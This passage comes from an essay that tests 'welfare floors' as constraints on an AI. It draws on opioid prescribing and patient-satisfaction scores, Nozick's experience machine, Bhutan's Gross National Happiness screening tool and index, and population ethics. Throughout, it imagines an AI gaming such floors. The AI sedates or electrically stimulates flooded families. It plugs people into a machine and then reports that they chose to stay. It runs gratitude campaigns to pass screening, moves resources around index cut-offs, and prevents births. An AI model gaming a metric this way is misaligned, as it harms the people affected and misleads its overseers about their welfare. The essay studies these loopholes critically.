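Several studies found no relationship between opioids and satisfaction scores. *Lack of Association Between Press Ganey Emergency Department Patient Satisfaction Scores and Emergency Department Administration of Analgesic Medications* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) looked at 4,749 emergency patients at two hospitals and found that those who had received opioids were no more satisfied than the others. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, summarises a study of surgical patients which found that opioid prescribing after operations was not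 associated with hospitals' HCAHPS pain scores. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) compared patients before and after their institution adopted a policy of prescribing fewer opioids. Satisfaction did not change significantly, but only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the policy began, too few to detect anything but a large drop.

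A much larger study, *Hospital Prescribing of Opioids to Medicare Beneficiaries* (Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic, 2016), did find a small association. It examined 623,957 hospital stays by patients who had not recently been taking opioids. About 15 per cent filled an opioid prescription within a week of leaving. The rate was 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals in the 75th percentile for the share of patients whose pain was always well controlled than at those in the 25th. Prescribing may raise scores, or hospitals that take pain seriously may just do more of everything to treat it.

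The timing is evidence against a large effect. Tefera and Lehrman point out that opioid prescriptions had been rising since the early 1990s, long before the survey existed. Prescriptions peaked in the early 2010s, around the time the payments began. So the payments cannot have started the epidemic, though they could have slowed the later decline in prescribing.

Nobody has shown that the payments led doctors to prescribe more opioids, or that prescribing more would have raised a hospital's score. Studies that compare scores with prescriptions can't rule out an effect on prescribing, because doctors might have prescribed more in the false belief that it would please patients, which would leave scores unchanged. A better test would compare the change in prescribing after October 2012 at hospitals subject to the payments with the change at the small rural hospitals that were exempt, although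 these differ from large hospitals in many other ways.

### Satisfaction, spending and deaths

Another concern was that satisfied patients might be getting worse care. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) used a national survey in which 51,946 adults rated their health care and how well their doctors communicated. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter were less likely than the least satisfied to visit an emergency department, but their odds of a hospital stay were 12 per cent higher and their health care spending was about 9 per cent higher. In a subgroup of 36,428 people followed for almost four years on average, the most satisfied had a 26 per cent higher risk of dying, with a margin of error from 5 to 53 per cent.

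Doctors could produce this pattern by giving patients whatever they ask for, since unnecessary tests and drugs can do harm. If so, paying for satisfaction would risk a Goodhart failure. But another explanation is that very ill people may see their doctors more often and come to value them more. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic illness and self-rated health, but these may not capture how ill someone is. They also did not study opioids or satisfaction with hospitals, so their result is weak evidence about HCAHPS.

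Other findings are more favourable to satisfaction scores. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used later data from the same national survey, covering 10,157 adults. More satisfied people again had higher spending, but they also had better physical and mental health. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a study by Tsai and colleagues, which found that Medicare spent an average of $2,698 less per major operation at hospitals with higher satisfaction. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites evidence that patients satisfied with their hospital care were less likely to return within 30 days.

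Patients' satisfaction therefore probably reflects the quality of their care to some extent. A rule that satisfaction must not fall would still miss someone who went home content with a month's supply of pills and later became dependent on them. HCAHPS contacts patients between two days and six weeks after they leave, when some are still taking the pills, and leaves out anyone who died in the hospital.

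### The experience machine

Dependence and overdose are reasons to object to opioids, but an AI might develop a drug without those dangers. If the drug kept the flooded families content for the rest of their lives, it isn't obvious what they would have lost.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the standard thought experiment on this question, a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and to live in contact with a reality that people have not made up. If he is right, more matters in a life than how it feels from the inside.

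A hedonist can accept that most people would refuse the machine but deny that refusing is good for them. People may refuse because they worry that the machine will break down or feel that they owe it to their families to stay, although Nozick asks us to set such worries aside. Hedonists can also explain why we care about reality. People who pursue real friendships and achievements usually end up happier than people who chase pleasure, so we learn to want these things for their own sake and keep wanting them even when a machine would make us happier.

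People may also refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested this by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could stay or return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed, and when it was that of a rich artist in Monaco, half did.

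Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84 per cent of his respondents refused the original offer, but they split almost evenly when choosing for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that 29 per cent would accept the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similar experiences.

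These results suggest that attachment to the status quo explains much of why people refuse the machine, but they do not show that hedonism is right. In De Brigard's version, this attachment favours staying in the machine, yet about half the students would have left a pleasant life for a real one they knew nothing about. They would have had little reason to take that risk if they had cared only about how life feels. Many people seem to value reality, though less firmly than Nozick supposed.

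For an AI under a welfare floor, whether it asked people before or after connecting them would matter a great deal. Most would probably refuse if asked beforehand. If the AI connected them first and then offered to let them out, perhaps half would stay, and it could report that they had chosen to.

### Electrodes for the flooded families

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make people happy. It could achieve this by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He calls this a perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI does what its goal literally requires in a way its programmers never intended. More careful wording may not help. If the AI is told to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent grins, and if it is forbidden to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that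 controls them. The AI may understand that its programmers would object, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

An AI under a welfare floor would only have to stimulate the members of each flooded family enough to make up the two points the family had lost. These people could keep their jobs and bring up their children, and a visitor might think they were coping well. This is less horrifying than Bostrom's scenario, but harder to notice and to tell apart from medicine.

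Doctors have already faced a version of this choice. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a man with electrodes in his brain to treat severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Raising the voltage made him happier, and he asked to go home with it set somewhat higher than his symptoms required, but his doctor refused.

### Where treatment ends

Painkillers, anaesthetics and antidepressants all act on feelings, so a well-being floor that barred the AI from acting on feelings at all would forbid much of medicine. Whoever writes the rule needs a test that separates treatment from sedation, and there are four obvious candidates.

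| | Did the person consent? | Are their beliefs true? | Can they go back? | Can they still respond to losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic for an operation | Usually | Yes | Yes | No, for a few hours |
| Antidepressant that works | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes, often better than before |
| Deep sedation of a dying patient | Often | Yes, until they lose consciousness | Often not | No |
| Mood pill offered to flooded families | Yes, but they have no dry house to choose instead | Yes | Yes, if they ever want to | Depends on the pill |
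| Sedative hidden in the water supply | No | Not about why they feel calm | Yes, if they find out | Less than before |
| Experience machine | Yes, if they chose it | No | Perhaps | No |

A floor on well-being should require consent where people can give it, which would rule out the hidden sedative. But the AI could flood a family's house, leave it flooded, and then offer them the pill. Accepting would be sensible, since the alternative is to be miserable in the same house. Consent from people already taking the pill is worth even less, because contentment makes them less likely to object. The test would have to be whether they would have agreed before the flood, when they could still have refused the reservoir as well.

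Requiring that well-being rest on true beliefs rules out Nozick's machine but not Bostrom's electrodes, because the families could know exactly what had happened to their houses and not mind. Treatment for depression may even make people's beliefs more accurate, if the illness had convinced them that they were worthless.

Reversibility is a useful precaution because people can stop a treatment if they discover it was a mistake. But surgeons sometimes cut a nerve pathway to relieve severe cancer pain, and this can be entirely justified even though it is permanent. A mood pill might be easy to give up, yet nobody taking it would feel any need to. Opioids are worse because dependence can prevent people from stopping even when they want to.

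The fourth test, whether people can still respond to real losses, comes closest to explaining what is wrong with sedating the flooded families. Distress often leads people to complain, move or demand repairs. Somebody born unable to feel pain can break a bone without noticing, and a population that felt no distress could also be harmed without noticing. Anaesthesia is acceptable because it is brief and doctors watch for injuries the patient cannot feel. Sedating a dying patient is acceptable when nothing more can be done about the cause of the pain. But the families' distress has a remedy that the AI could provide.

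Even this test has a gap. Keep aspirations at 5, so that a family's score equals its conditions, c. A pill could work in either of two ways:

lifting mood: score = c + 2

blunting feeling: score = 7 − k(7 − c), where k is 1 for someone who feels losses fully and 0 for someone who doesn't feel them at all.

After the flood c is 5, so the first pill brings the score back to 7, and so does the second if k is 0. If conditions then worsen by another point, the score drops to 6 with the first pill but stays at 7 with the second. The test therefore detects a pill that blunts feeling but not one that lifts mood, even though both hide the flood's effect on the score. Blunting would also be hard to prove from surveys. Scores might fall less after a job loss because people feel less, but Harrison found such a change in Germany and attributed it to rescaling.

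A floor could avoid some of these difficulties by allowing relief without giving the AI credit for it. The AI could offer the pill to any family that wanted it, but the statisticians would subtract the pill's effect before checking the average. The flooded families would count as 5 while feeling like 7, and the AI would still have to repair their houses. The statisticians would have to adjust the reference level the same way, so that people already taking antidepressants did not distort the comparison. CMS did something similar in 2016, when it kept asking patients about their pain but stopped basing hospital payments on the answers.

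To make the subtraction, statisticians would need to measure how much the pill adds, which they could do with a randomised trial that the AI did not run. Deciding which kinds of relief to subtract is harder. Comfort from neighbours, music and religion also raises a flooded family's spirits without draining the house. Few people would want to call that sedation, but an AI able to arrange comfort on a large scale could use it for the same purpose as the pill.

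## Bhutan's happiness test for policies, and the people it expelled

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of fewer than a million people, has come closer than most countries to binding itself to a welfare floor. Its fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, said in the 1970s that Gross National Happiness mattered more than the size of the economy, and since 2008 the state has had a constitutional duty to promote the conditions for pursuing it. Before a new policy starts, the ministry proposing it has to show that it would not, on balance, make people's lives worse. The deciding number is therefore based on officials' forecasts rather than a survey.

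### Scoring a policy from 1 to 4

Penjore (2008), in *GNH Screening Tool*, set out an early version of the test for the Centre for Bhutan Studies, a research institute that works for the government. It had 23 variables, including pollution, health, time with family and spiritual pursuits. By 2011, when the secretary of the Gross National Happiness Commission, then the country's planning body, presented the tool abroad, there were 26. Officials choose one of four answers for each. For stress, they choose 1 if the policy will increase it, 2 if they don't know, 3 if it will have no appreciable effect, and 4 if it will reduce stress. The Commission averages the officials' answers on each variable and adds up the averages:

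T = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₆

The highest possible total is 26 × 4 = 104, and a policy with no effect on anything scores 26 × 3 = 78.

Sources differ on whether a score of exactly 78 is enough. According to the Commission's 2011 slides, a proposal should score above the neutral total, so 78 would fail. Penjore treats the neutral total as the minimum for approval. So do Sithey, Sharma and colleagues in *Interpreting the GNH Determinants From Health Policy Perspective*, which describes a later version with 22 variables and a pass mark of 66. On paper, a tie failed under the 26-variable version but passed under the other two. An exact tie is unlikely when a panel averages many people's answers, but in principle the strict reading requires an improvement, while the other only forbids a decline.

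Under either reading, benefits can make up for harms. Compared with a neutral answer, a harm lowers the score by two points, an unknown effect lowers it by one, and a benefit raises it by one. A policy could therefore harm people on 8 of the 26 variables and still pass if it helped them on the other 18, since its score would be 8 × 1 + 18 × 4 = 80.

A plan can also score higher on the tool by changing people. Suppose officials using Penjore's version, where 69 is neutral, give the reservoir a 1 for economic security, because some families lose their houses, and a 3 for everything else. The total is 67 and the reservoir fails. Then the AI adds a national campaign to teach gratitude. One of Penjore's variables covers people's feelings of material well-being, another covers stress, and a third covers the importance of compassion, generosity and gratitude. If officials raise all three scores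 to 4 because of the campaign, the total rises to 70 and the plan passes, even though the families still lose their houses.

### Twenty-four officials and the World Trade Organization

The best-known use of the tool concerned the World Trade Organization (WTO), which Bhutan had applied to join in 1999. When 24 officials discussed membership openly, 19 were in favour and 5 against. When they used the screening tool, 5 were in favour and 19 against, so at least 14 must have changed sides.

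The officials may have thought of things they had overlooked in the discussion. If so, the second result is the better guide to what they thought about membership as a whole. Karma Tshiteem, the Commission's secretary, defended the tool as a way to raise neglected issues. In *Bhutan*, Batra quotes him as accepting that the scores can be subjective but saying that the aim is to enrich debate. Tshiteem thought that without the tool, policymakers would look mainly at the economy, health, education and living standards, and neglect community life, culture and how people spend their time.

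But a proposal also loses a point each time an official answers "don't know," and nobody can say with much confidence how a trade agreement will affect family life or wildlife. Penjore's manual includes an invented example of this decision, with four imaginary evaluators and 23 variables. The policy scores 61.75 and fails. Two of the scores are 5 and 6, which the scale doesn't allow. Replacing them with 4s lowers the total to 61, eight points short of neutral.

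Of the 92 answers in the example, 29 are "don't know". Counting those as neutral would add 29 / 4 = 7.25 points and bring the total to 68.25, almost enough to pass. Penjore made these numbers up, so they can't explain the real vote, but they show that a policy can fail by a wide margin mostly because its effects are uncertain. Scoring "don't know" below neutral is a reasonable caution when a decision is hard to reverse, but it also gives a ministry that wants its policy to pass a reason to answer "no effect" when it doesn't know.

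The setting may also have mattered, because junior officials may hesitate to contradict senior ones in an open discussion. The Gross National Happiness Commission's 2014 *Protocol for Policy Formulation* tells participants to score individually, and if the 24 officials did the same, some may have given a more honest answer. Any of these explanations would mean that the result depended on the procedure, since the officials and the proposal stayed the same. Whoever picks the procedure then has considerable influence over whether a policy meets the floor.

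The question of WTO membership stayed open after the vote. Bhutan held four rounds of formal talks with the WTO between 2003 and 2008 and then stopped. According to The Diplomat's *Bhutan's Long Journey Into the World Trade Organization* (2024), prominent opponents had feared that WTO rules would clash with the country's happiness index. BBS's *Cabinet still unsure about accession to WTO* (2016) reported that the cabinet was still undecided that January. The cabinet approved a return to the talks in June 2025, and BBS's *Bhutan resumes WTO accession negotiations after more than 18 years* describes the first meeting, held in Geneva in mid-2026. The government now hopes to join by the end of 2028. The minister in charge argues in Business Bhutan's *Bhutan Revives WTO Push as 17 Key Accession Documents Near Submission* that membership will make the economy more resilient and trade more predictable.

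### A clean energy policy with a corruption problem

In the other well-documented case, the tool was easier on a proposal. The economic affairs ministry and the Commission each scored a draft policy on renewable energy. Their results, which the Gross National Happiness Commission published side by side, were both comfortably above 78. Both panels also gave scores below 3 for equity, corruption, the judiciary, gender equality and stress. Matching the scores to the variables by their order gives these figures:

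| | Ministry's panel | Commission's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 86.46 | 83.40 |
| Variables below 3 | 7 of 26 | 11 of 26 |
| Equity | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Corruption | 2.93 | 1.40 |
| Stress | 2.73 | 2.00 |

For the average to be as low as 1.40, at least 60 per cent of the Commission's panel must have answered 1, meaning that they expected the policy to make corruption worse. This follows because everyone else answered at least 2. Under Penjore's manual, a policy with a negative impact must be rejected, but his method bases the result only on the total. The 11 low scores lowered the energy policy's total by about 5.0 points, but another 12 variables were above neutral and raised it by about 10.4, so the policy passed with 5.4 points to spare.

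The ministry, which was scoring its own policy, was much less worried about corruption than the Commission's panel was. This may have been self-interest, or its staff may have known about safeguards that the Commission's panel did not. The second panel was a useful check either way, but the disagreement did not change the result because both totals were above 78.

The form asks anyone who answers 1 or 2 to propose a way of reducing the harm, and the Commission noted that the five weak areas needed improvement. But the policy could pass without reaching 3 in any of them.

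The obvious fix is to require a score of at least 3 on every variable, which would replace one minimum with 26. This resembles the dominance ordering that Sen described and has the same drawback. The energy policy would have failed on 11 variables. Some of those scores were 2.93, which a panel of 15 can produce if one person answers "don't know" and the rest see no effect. A less strict rule could reject a policy only if most of the panel expected harm on some variable. The energy policy would still have failed on corruption, but one unsure official could not have blocked it.

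### What became of the tool

By June 2017 the Commission had approved 22 policies, according to Sithey and colleagues. A source told The Bhutanese (*Doing away with GNHC is fine but planning and policy vetting should*) that the cabinet had never overturned a policy the Commission had passed. The source also complained about decisions that had bypassed the process. One lowered the school starting age from six to five under pressure from some urban parents, and classrooms then became overcrowded.

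*GNH Policy Screening Tool* (Ugyel, 2024) draws on interviews about how officials used the tool for an economic policy in 2016. Ugyel lists "window dressing" among the issues but still considers the tool an innovative way to make policy.

The government abolished the Commission in October 2022 as part of a reorganisation of the civil service. Two of its six divisions went to the cabinet's office and four to the finance ministry, according to *Gross National Happiness Commission officially dissolves* (Passang, 2022). The prime minister said a committee of senior civil servants would vet policies instead. The tool seems to have survived. Business Bhutan's *The Policy Formulation Process* describes it as a current requirement with 22 variables, but also mentions reports that officials have had trouble following the procedure since the Commission closed.

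### Counting what people have enough of

The screening tool only predicts a policy's effects. Bhutan measures how people are actually living with a separate survey and the Gross National Happiness Index. *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) reports the latest results, from interviews with 11,052 people aged 15 and over.

The index has nine domains, each with the same weight: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, culture, community, government, ecology and living standards. Within these are 33 indicators, and each has a cut-off for what counts as enough. For schooling, the cut-off is six years. Someone with five years falls short, while someone with sixteen counts the same as someone with six. Adding up the weights of the indicators on which a person has enough gives a sufficiency score between 0 and 100 per cent. People who reach 66 per cent count as happy, and the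 rest are "not yet happy". The index is then

GNH = H + (1 − H) × A

where H is the share of people who are happy and A is the average sufficiency score of those who are not. In 2022, 48.1 per cent of Bhutanese were happy by this definition and the index was 0.781, which means that A was about 0.58:

0.481 + 0.519 × 0.578 = 0.781.

In Bhutan's index, "happy" means having enough of the things on a list, only some of which concern feelings, so the word can easily mislead. Asia News Network (2023) reported that 93.6 per cent of Bhutanese said they felt happy, but that figure is the share who had enough on at least half of the weighted indicators. Many of them fell below the index's own line for happiness.

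The index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2015 and was higher again in 2022, so Bhutan would have met a floor set in either earlier year. Most of the latest rise came from better housing, income, schooling, services and literacy. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) reports that mental health, the number of healthy days, and participation in culture and politics all got worse over the same period. The pandemic may explain much of this decline. As with the energy policy, gains in some areas outweighed losses in others, so the total did not show the losses.

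In a foreword to the 2022 results, the economist James Foster praises the index for combining many sides of life without requiring everyone to flourish in the same way. A monk and a shopkeeper can both reach 66 per cent with quite different lives. He also values the government's ability to break the results down by district, age, sex and occupation to see who needs help.

### Gaming a threshold

Because of the cut-offs, a government can't game the index by making rich people richer or giving graduates another degree. An AI couldn't rely only on making people content, because the psychological domain is just one-ninth of the total. Persuasion might also improve people's answers about their health or the government's performance, but it would not add a year of schooling or a room to a house.

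The cut-off for happiness is easier to exploit. A person just below 66 per cent adds about 0.66 to the sum that the index averages, but adds 1 after reaching the cut-off. Someone already above it can become worse off without lowering the index, as long as they stay above it. The average happy person in 2022 had a sufficiency score of 72.8 per cent, almost seven points more than necessary. A person with 80 per cent could lose everything in the health domain, which is worth 11.1 points, and still count as fully happy.

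An AI that understood this could raise the index while taking more from some people than it gave to others. Suppose two people each have enough on 60 per cent of the weighted indicators, and the AI moves resources from one to the other.

| | First person | Second person | Average sufficiency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After | 66% | 30% | 48% | 0.65 |

The first person gains 6 points and the second loses 30, yet the index rises, because (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65. Contentment can have a large effect at the same point. Someone with 55 per cent who fell short on the whole psychological domain would reach 66.1 per cent if the AI changed only that domain.

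The cut-offs for single indicators leave a similar gap. Once someone is below the line for income or schooling, making them poorer or taking away another year of school doesn't lower the index any further. To keep the index from falling, an AI deciding who should bear a burden would do best to choose people who are already far below several cut-offs, or far enough above them to stay above after the loss.

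A second floor, on average sufficiency, would prevent the trade in the table, which lowers that average from 60 to 48 per cent. It would not protect people already below the individual cut-offs, because further losses don't change their sufficiency scores. To protect them, the index would have to measure how far people fall short of each cut-off.

### The people who were no longer there

All these figures come from interviews with people living in Bhutan. Around 1990, the government drove out roughly a sixth of the population, most of them Nepali-speaking Lhotshampa from the south.

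The Nation's *The Enigma of Bhutan* traces the expulsion to a 1988 census, which suggested to the royal family that the Lhotshampa might become a majority. In January 1989 the king proclaimed a policy of "One Nation, One People". Everyone had to wear the dress of the Drukpa, the country's ruling ethnic group, and schools stopped teaching Nepali. A recent citizenship law also required the Lhotshampa to produce tax receipts from before 1958 to prove they were not illegal immigrants. Peaceful protests followed, and some later turned into vandalism and attacks on police. Security forces made arrests, and the authorities branded people associated with the protests traitors and expelled them.

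Dilli Ram Dhimal, a farmer whose father and grandfather were born in Bhutan, owned a house and six acres of rice paddy in the village of Lali. In June 1992 the district magistrate arrived with soldiers and gave the villagers seven days to leave the country. Dhimal released his cattle and left with his wife and five children, expecting to be back within weeks.

By 1992 about 80,000 people had crossed into India, where army trucks took them on to the border with Nepal. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, commissioned a report in 1995, which The Nation quotes. Refugees who had left in the first eighteen months or so after the demonstrations commonly said they had fled because of physical abuse or fear of it. The report found that such abuse had since declined, but cases of torture continued in police stations and prisons. Refugees said the authorities released many detainees only after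 they agreed to leave Bhutan. By 2007 about 108,000 people lived in seven camps in Nepal, including children born there.

The government denies that this was ethnic cleansing. It says the refugees were illegal immigrants who arrived after 1958 and never had a claim to citizenship, and the king said his edicts would preserve Bhutan's cultural heritage. Officials also point out that many Lhotshampa still live in Bhutan and that voters elected several of them to the National Assembly in 2008. But a missing tax receipt from thirty years ago doesn't prove that a farmer arrived recently, and when The Nation's reporter interviewed dozens of people in the camps, nearly all produced Bhutanese citizenship cards.

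There is no evidence that the government expelled people to raise a happiness score. It could hardly have done so, because the first pilot survey came in 2006 and the first index in 2010. But Bhutan's figures still leave out the people it expelled, just as they would if that had been the purpose. A floor set at the 2010 level would be based on the population that remained after the expulsion, so nothing that happened to the people in the camps could breach it. A survey in 1988 would have recorded the fear and anger of the Lhotshampa while they were in Bhutan, then stopped recording them when they crossed the border.

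In *Gross national distress*, a review of a government report on Bhutan's development, Lal remarks that figures per person look much rosier when a country removes a sixth of its people. This is clearest for something like hydropower income, which fewer people then share. An average of survey scores rises only if the people removed would have scored lower, on average, than those who remain. They probably would have on at least the indicator for Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of etiquette and conduct. An index that rewards attachment to the majority's customs will tend to give lower scores to people brought up with different ones.

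The expulsion is linked more to the happiness policy's goal than to its measure. Preserving culture is one of the policy's official aims, and the king gave the same reason for his edicts. Meier and Chakrabarti (2016), in *The Paradox of Happiness*, argue that Bhutan has restricted minorities' rights to maintain a uniform national identity in its pursuit of happiness. They also acknowledge the policy's achievements. The number of doctors rose from 50 in 2002 to 244 in 2014, basic health care is free, and the maternal death rate is well below the regional average. A defender can fairly say that these gains are real and that the expulsion is a reason to extend them to everyone, not to give up on happiness as a goal.

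The screening tool probably would not have stopped the edicts of 1989. Penjore's version scores policies on individual rights and discrimination, and an honest panel would have given the edicts a 1 on both. But those scores would have taken only four points off the total, and a panel of officials who shared the king's view of the national culture might have made up the points on other criteria. The edicts might never have reached a panel, because the 2014 protocol exempts royal commands and "national exigencies" from screening.

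One way to repair the survey would be to apply the floor to everyone who lived in the country at the reference date, wherever they live now. Statisticians would have to interview the refugees in their camps, and in the 1990s they would have found a large loss of well-being. But Western countries later took in more than 60,000 of the refugees, most of whom went to the United States. If enough of them eventually became more satisfied than they had been in Bhutan, the average would recover and the expulsion would comply with the floor. A rule against driving people out would forbid the expulsion regardless of how well they did afterwards.

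## Choosing who comes to exist

An AI that is forbidden to drive anyone out of a country can still influence who is born there. Every large policy does this, mostly by accident. A new railway or a rise in the price of fuel changes where people live and whom they meet, and a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. A welfare floor compares a society at two dates, and if the dates are a century apart, almost nobody alive at the first will still be alive at the second.

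### Inheriting a depleted world

The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this with a choice he called Depletion, in which a society can either use up its natural resources or conserve them. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, adapts it to climate change. Under "Business As Usual", people burn the cheapest fuel, and they, their children and perhaps their grandchildren live well. Sometime in the next century life gets much worse and stays worse for several centuries, though it remains worth living. Under "Sustainability", the first few generations give up a little and everyone after them does much better. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, puts numbers on a choice of this kind:

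| | Present people | Future group A | Future group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | Never exist | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | Never exist |

The members of group A have half the well-being that group B would have had, but the decision did not make them worse off. If their ancestors had conserved, different people would have met, married and had children, and group A would not exist. Exploiting therefore benefits the present generation and harms no particular person. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

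*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) compares two women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. If she refuses, she harms the child. Clare is not yet pregnant. A child she conceives now will die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait. Yet if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because waiting would have produced a different child.

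This is a serious problem for a person-affecting floor, a rule against making any particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the reservoir example, such a rule has the advantage of stopping the AI from flooding 20 people and offsetting the harm to the average with other people's gains. But it covers fewer people as those it protects die. Suppose a policy changes the identity of everyone conceived more than ten years after it starts. A century after the policy starts, the rule covers only people who are about ninety or older. The AI could let everyone else's lives get worse until they were barely worth living without breaking the rule, because those people would not otherwise have existed.

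Some philosophers accept this result. By Parfit's account, David Boonin grants that such choices can make things go much worse but denies that they can be wrong if they are worse for nobody. Boonin admits that this is hard to believe about an energy policy whose toxic waste will leak in five hundred years and kill tens of thousands of people. Others say that the policy violates the victims' rights. Parfit answers with a third woman, Sarah, who can only have children who will die at forty. Most people think it is permissible for Sarah to have a child. Clare's child would get the same life as Sarah's, so if Sarah violates no right, neither does Clare. He argues that Clare's choice is wrong because she could easily have had a different child with a better life.

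For cases where the same number of people will exist either way, Parfit had earlier proposed a principle he called Q: it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life. A floor on the average works much like Q. It measures how well people in a society are doing, whether or not they are the same people as before, so it would detect a drop from 100 to 50. But Q does not cover cases where the number of people changes. Parfit thought these cases the hardest, and they are also where an average is easiest to manipulate.

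### Averages, totals and minimums

If 80 people in a society of 100 score 8 for well-being and the other 20 score 3, the average is (640 + 60) / 100 = 7, which becomes the floor. A project that lowers everyone's score by 0.8 would bring the average down to 6.2, so the rule forbids it. But if the AI first prevents the 20 from being born, the other 80 score 7.2 after the same loss. The project then complies, although it makes everyone who exists worse off.

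A floor on average well-being also blocks changes that hurt nobody. If 100 people average 7.2 and the floor is 7, adding 40 people who score 6 and are glad to be alive would lower the average to 6.86 and breach the rule. Adding two people who score 0, the worst life they can imagine, would leave it at 7.06. The AI could therefore create the two miserable lives but not the 40 good ones. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and it is one reason few of them think that a higher average always makes a population better.

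A floor on total well-being doesn't reward the AI for a smaller population. Without the 20, the total after the project is 80 × 7.2 = 576, compared with 700 at the start. But more people can now make up for worse lives. A society of 350 people at 2 has the same total as one of 100 people at 7, so the AI could let everyone's life get worse as long as there were enough people. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the general claim that, for any population of very happy people, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Defenders of the total view often accept this, arguing that people cannot picture very large numbers and that a life barely worth living is still good to have.

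Unlike averaging, adding up scores also requires a zero point. A life at 0 on the Gallup ladder may be much worse than never existing. If life becomes worth living at 1, the two totals are 100 × 6 = 600 and 350 × 1 = 350, and the AI would need 600 people at 2 to comply. If it becomes worth living at 3, each life at 2 lowers the total, so no number of them would be enough. In the ladder question, Gallup doesn't ask people where this point lies.

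Some philosophers hold a critical-level view, on which a new life improves a population only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some level α, set above the point where life becomes worth living. The value of a population is then N × (Q − α), where N is the number of people and Q is their average well-being. With α = 4, 100 people at 7 count for 300 and 350 people at 2 count for −700. The AI could still comply with 300 people at 5, who also count for 300. A higher α would require better lives, but more people who are glad to be alive would then count as a loss.

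A floor on the lowest score would stop the AI from offsetting the misery of the worst off with other people's gains. But the lowest score in the example is 3, so if the 20 are never born, the AI may lower everybody else from 8 to 3. In a large country somebody will usually answer 0, so a floor taken from a survey would protect no one. If lawmakers set the floor at 3 instead, even a benevolent AI would have reason to prevent births. Suppose one child in a thousand will have a life below 3 whatever anyone does. The chance that 5,000 births include no such child is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

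Lawmakers might impose all three floors at once, so that each prevents some of the harm the others allow. The AI could still comply by replacing the 20 with 18 newcomers who score 7. The total would be 576 + 126 = 702, the average 7.16 and the lowest score 7, although each of the other 80 people would have lost 0.8 points.

### Wants that never arise

The newcomers help because their satisfaction counts as much as anyone else's. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues, however, that creating satisfied people does no good in itself. On his view, antifrustrationism, a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, so only frustrated preferences affect how good a world is. Singer develops a similar "debit" view, in which creating a want opens a debt and satisfying the want only settles it. People take a walk to work up an appetite because they will enjoy dinner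 more, but they don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

A floor based on this view would forbid any increase in frustration. If a person's frustrated wants equal 10 minus their score, the society starts with 80 × 2 + 20 × 7 = 300 units of frustration. Each of the 20 newcomers who scored 9 in the reservoir example would now add a unit. But removing the 20 people who score 3 would reduce the total to 80 × 2.8 = 224, even after everyone else loses 0.8 points. The 18 newcomers at 7 could then be added without taking the total above 300.

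Almost everyone has some unsatisfied wants, so on a pure debit view even the birth of a very happy child makes the world slightly worse. Singer recognises this problem and adds that some things, such as happiness, have value independent of anyone's preferences. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this leaves Singer with a dilemma. If happiness can outweigh frustrated wants, enough happy newcomers could outweigh one person's wish to go on living. If it can't, having children is wrong. McMahan rejects the debit view itself. He points out that people begin life with no desires, so if satisfying a new desire only returned them to zero, satisfying desires could never do them any positive good.

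### A world with nobody in it

The cheapest way to satisfy some of these floors is to have no people at all.

| Floor | At the reference date | The 20 are never born, the rest lose 0.8 | The same, with 18 newcomers at 7 | Nobody exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 7.2, complies | 7.16, complies | Undefined |
| Total | 700 | 576, breach | 702, complies | 0, breach |
| Total above a critical level of 4 | 300 | 256, breach | 310, complies | 0, breach |
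| Minimum | 3 | 7.2, complies | 7, complies | Nobody is below 3, so it complies |
| Frustration, which must not rise | 300 | 224, complies | 278, complies | 0, complies |
| Harm to particular people | None | Breach if the 80 would have existed anyway | Breach if the 80 would have existed anyway | Complies if those now alive lose nothing |

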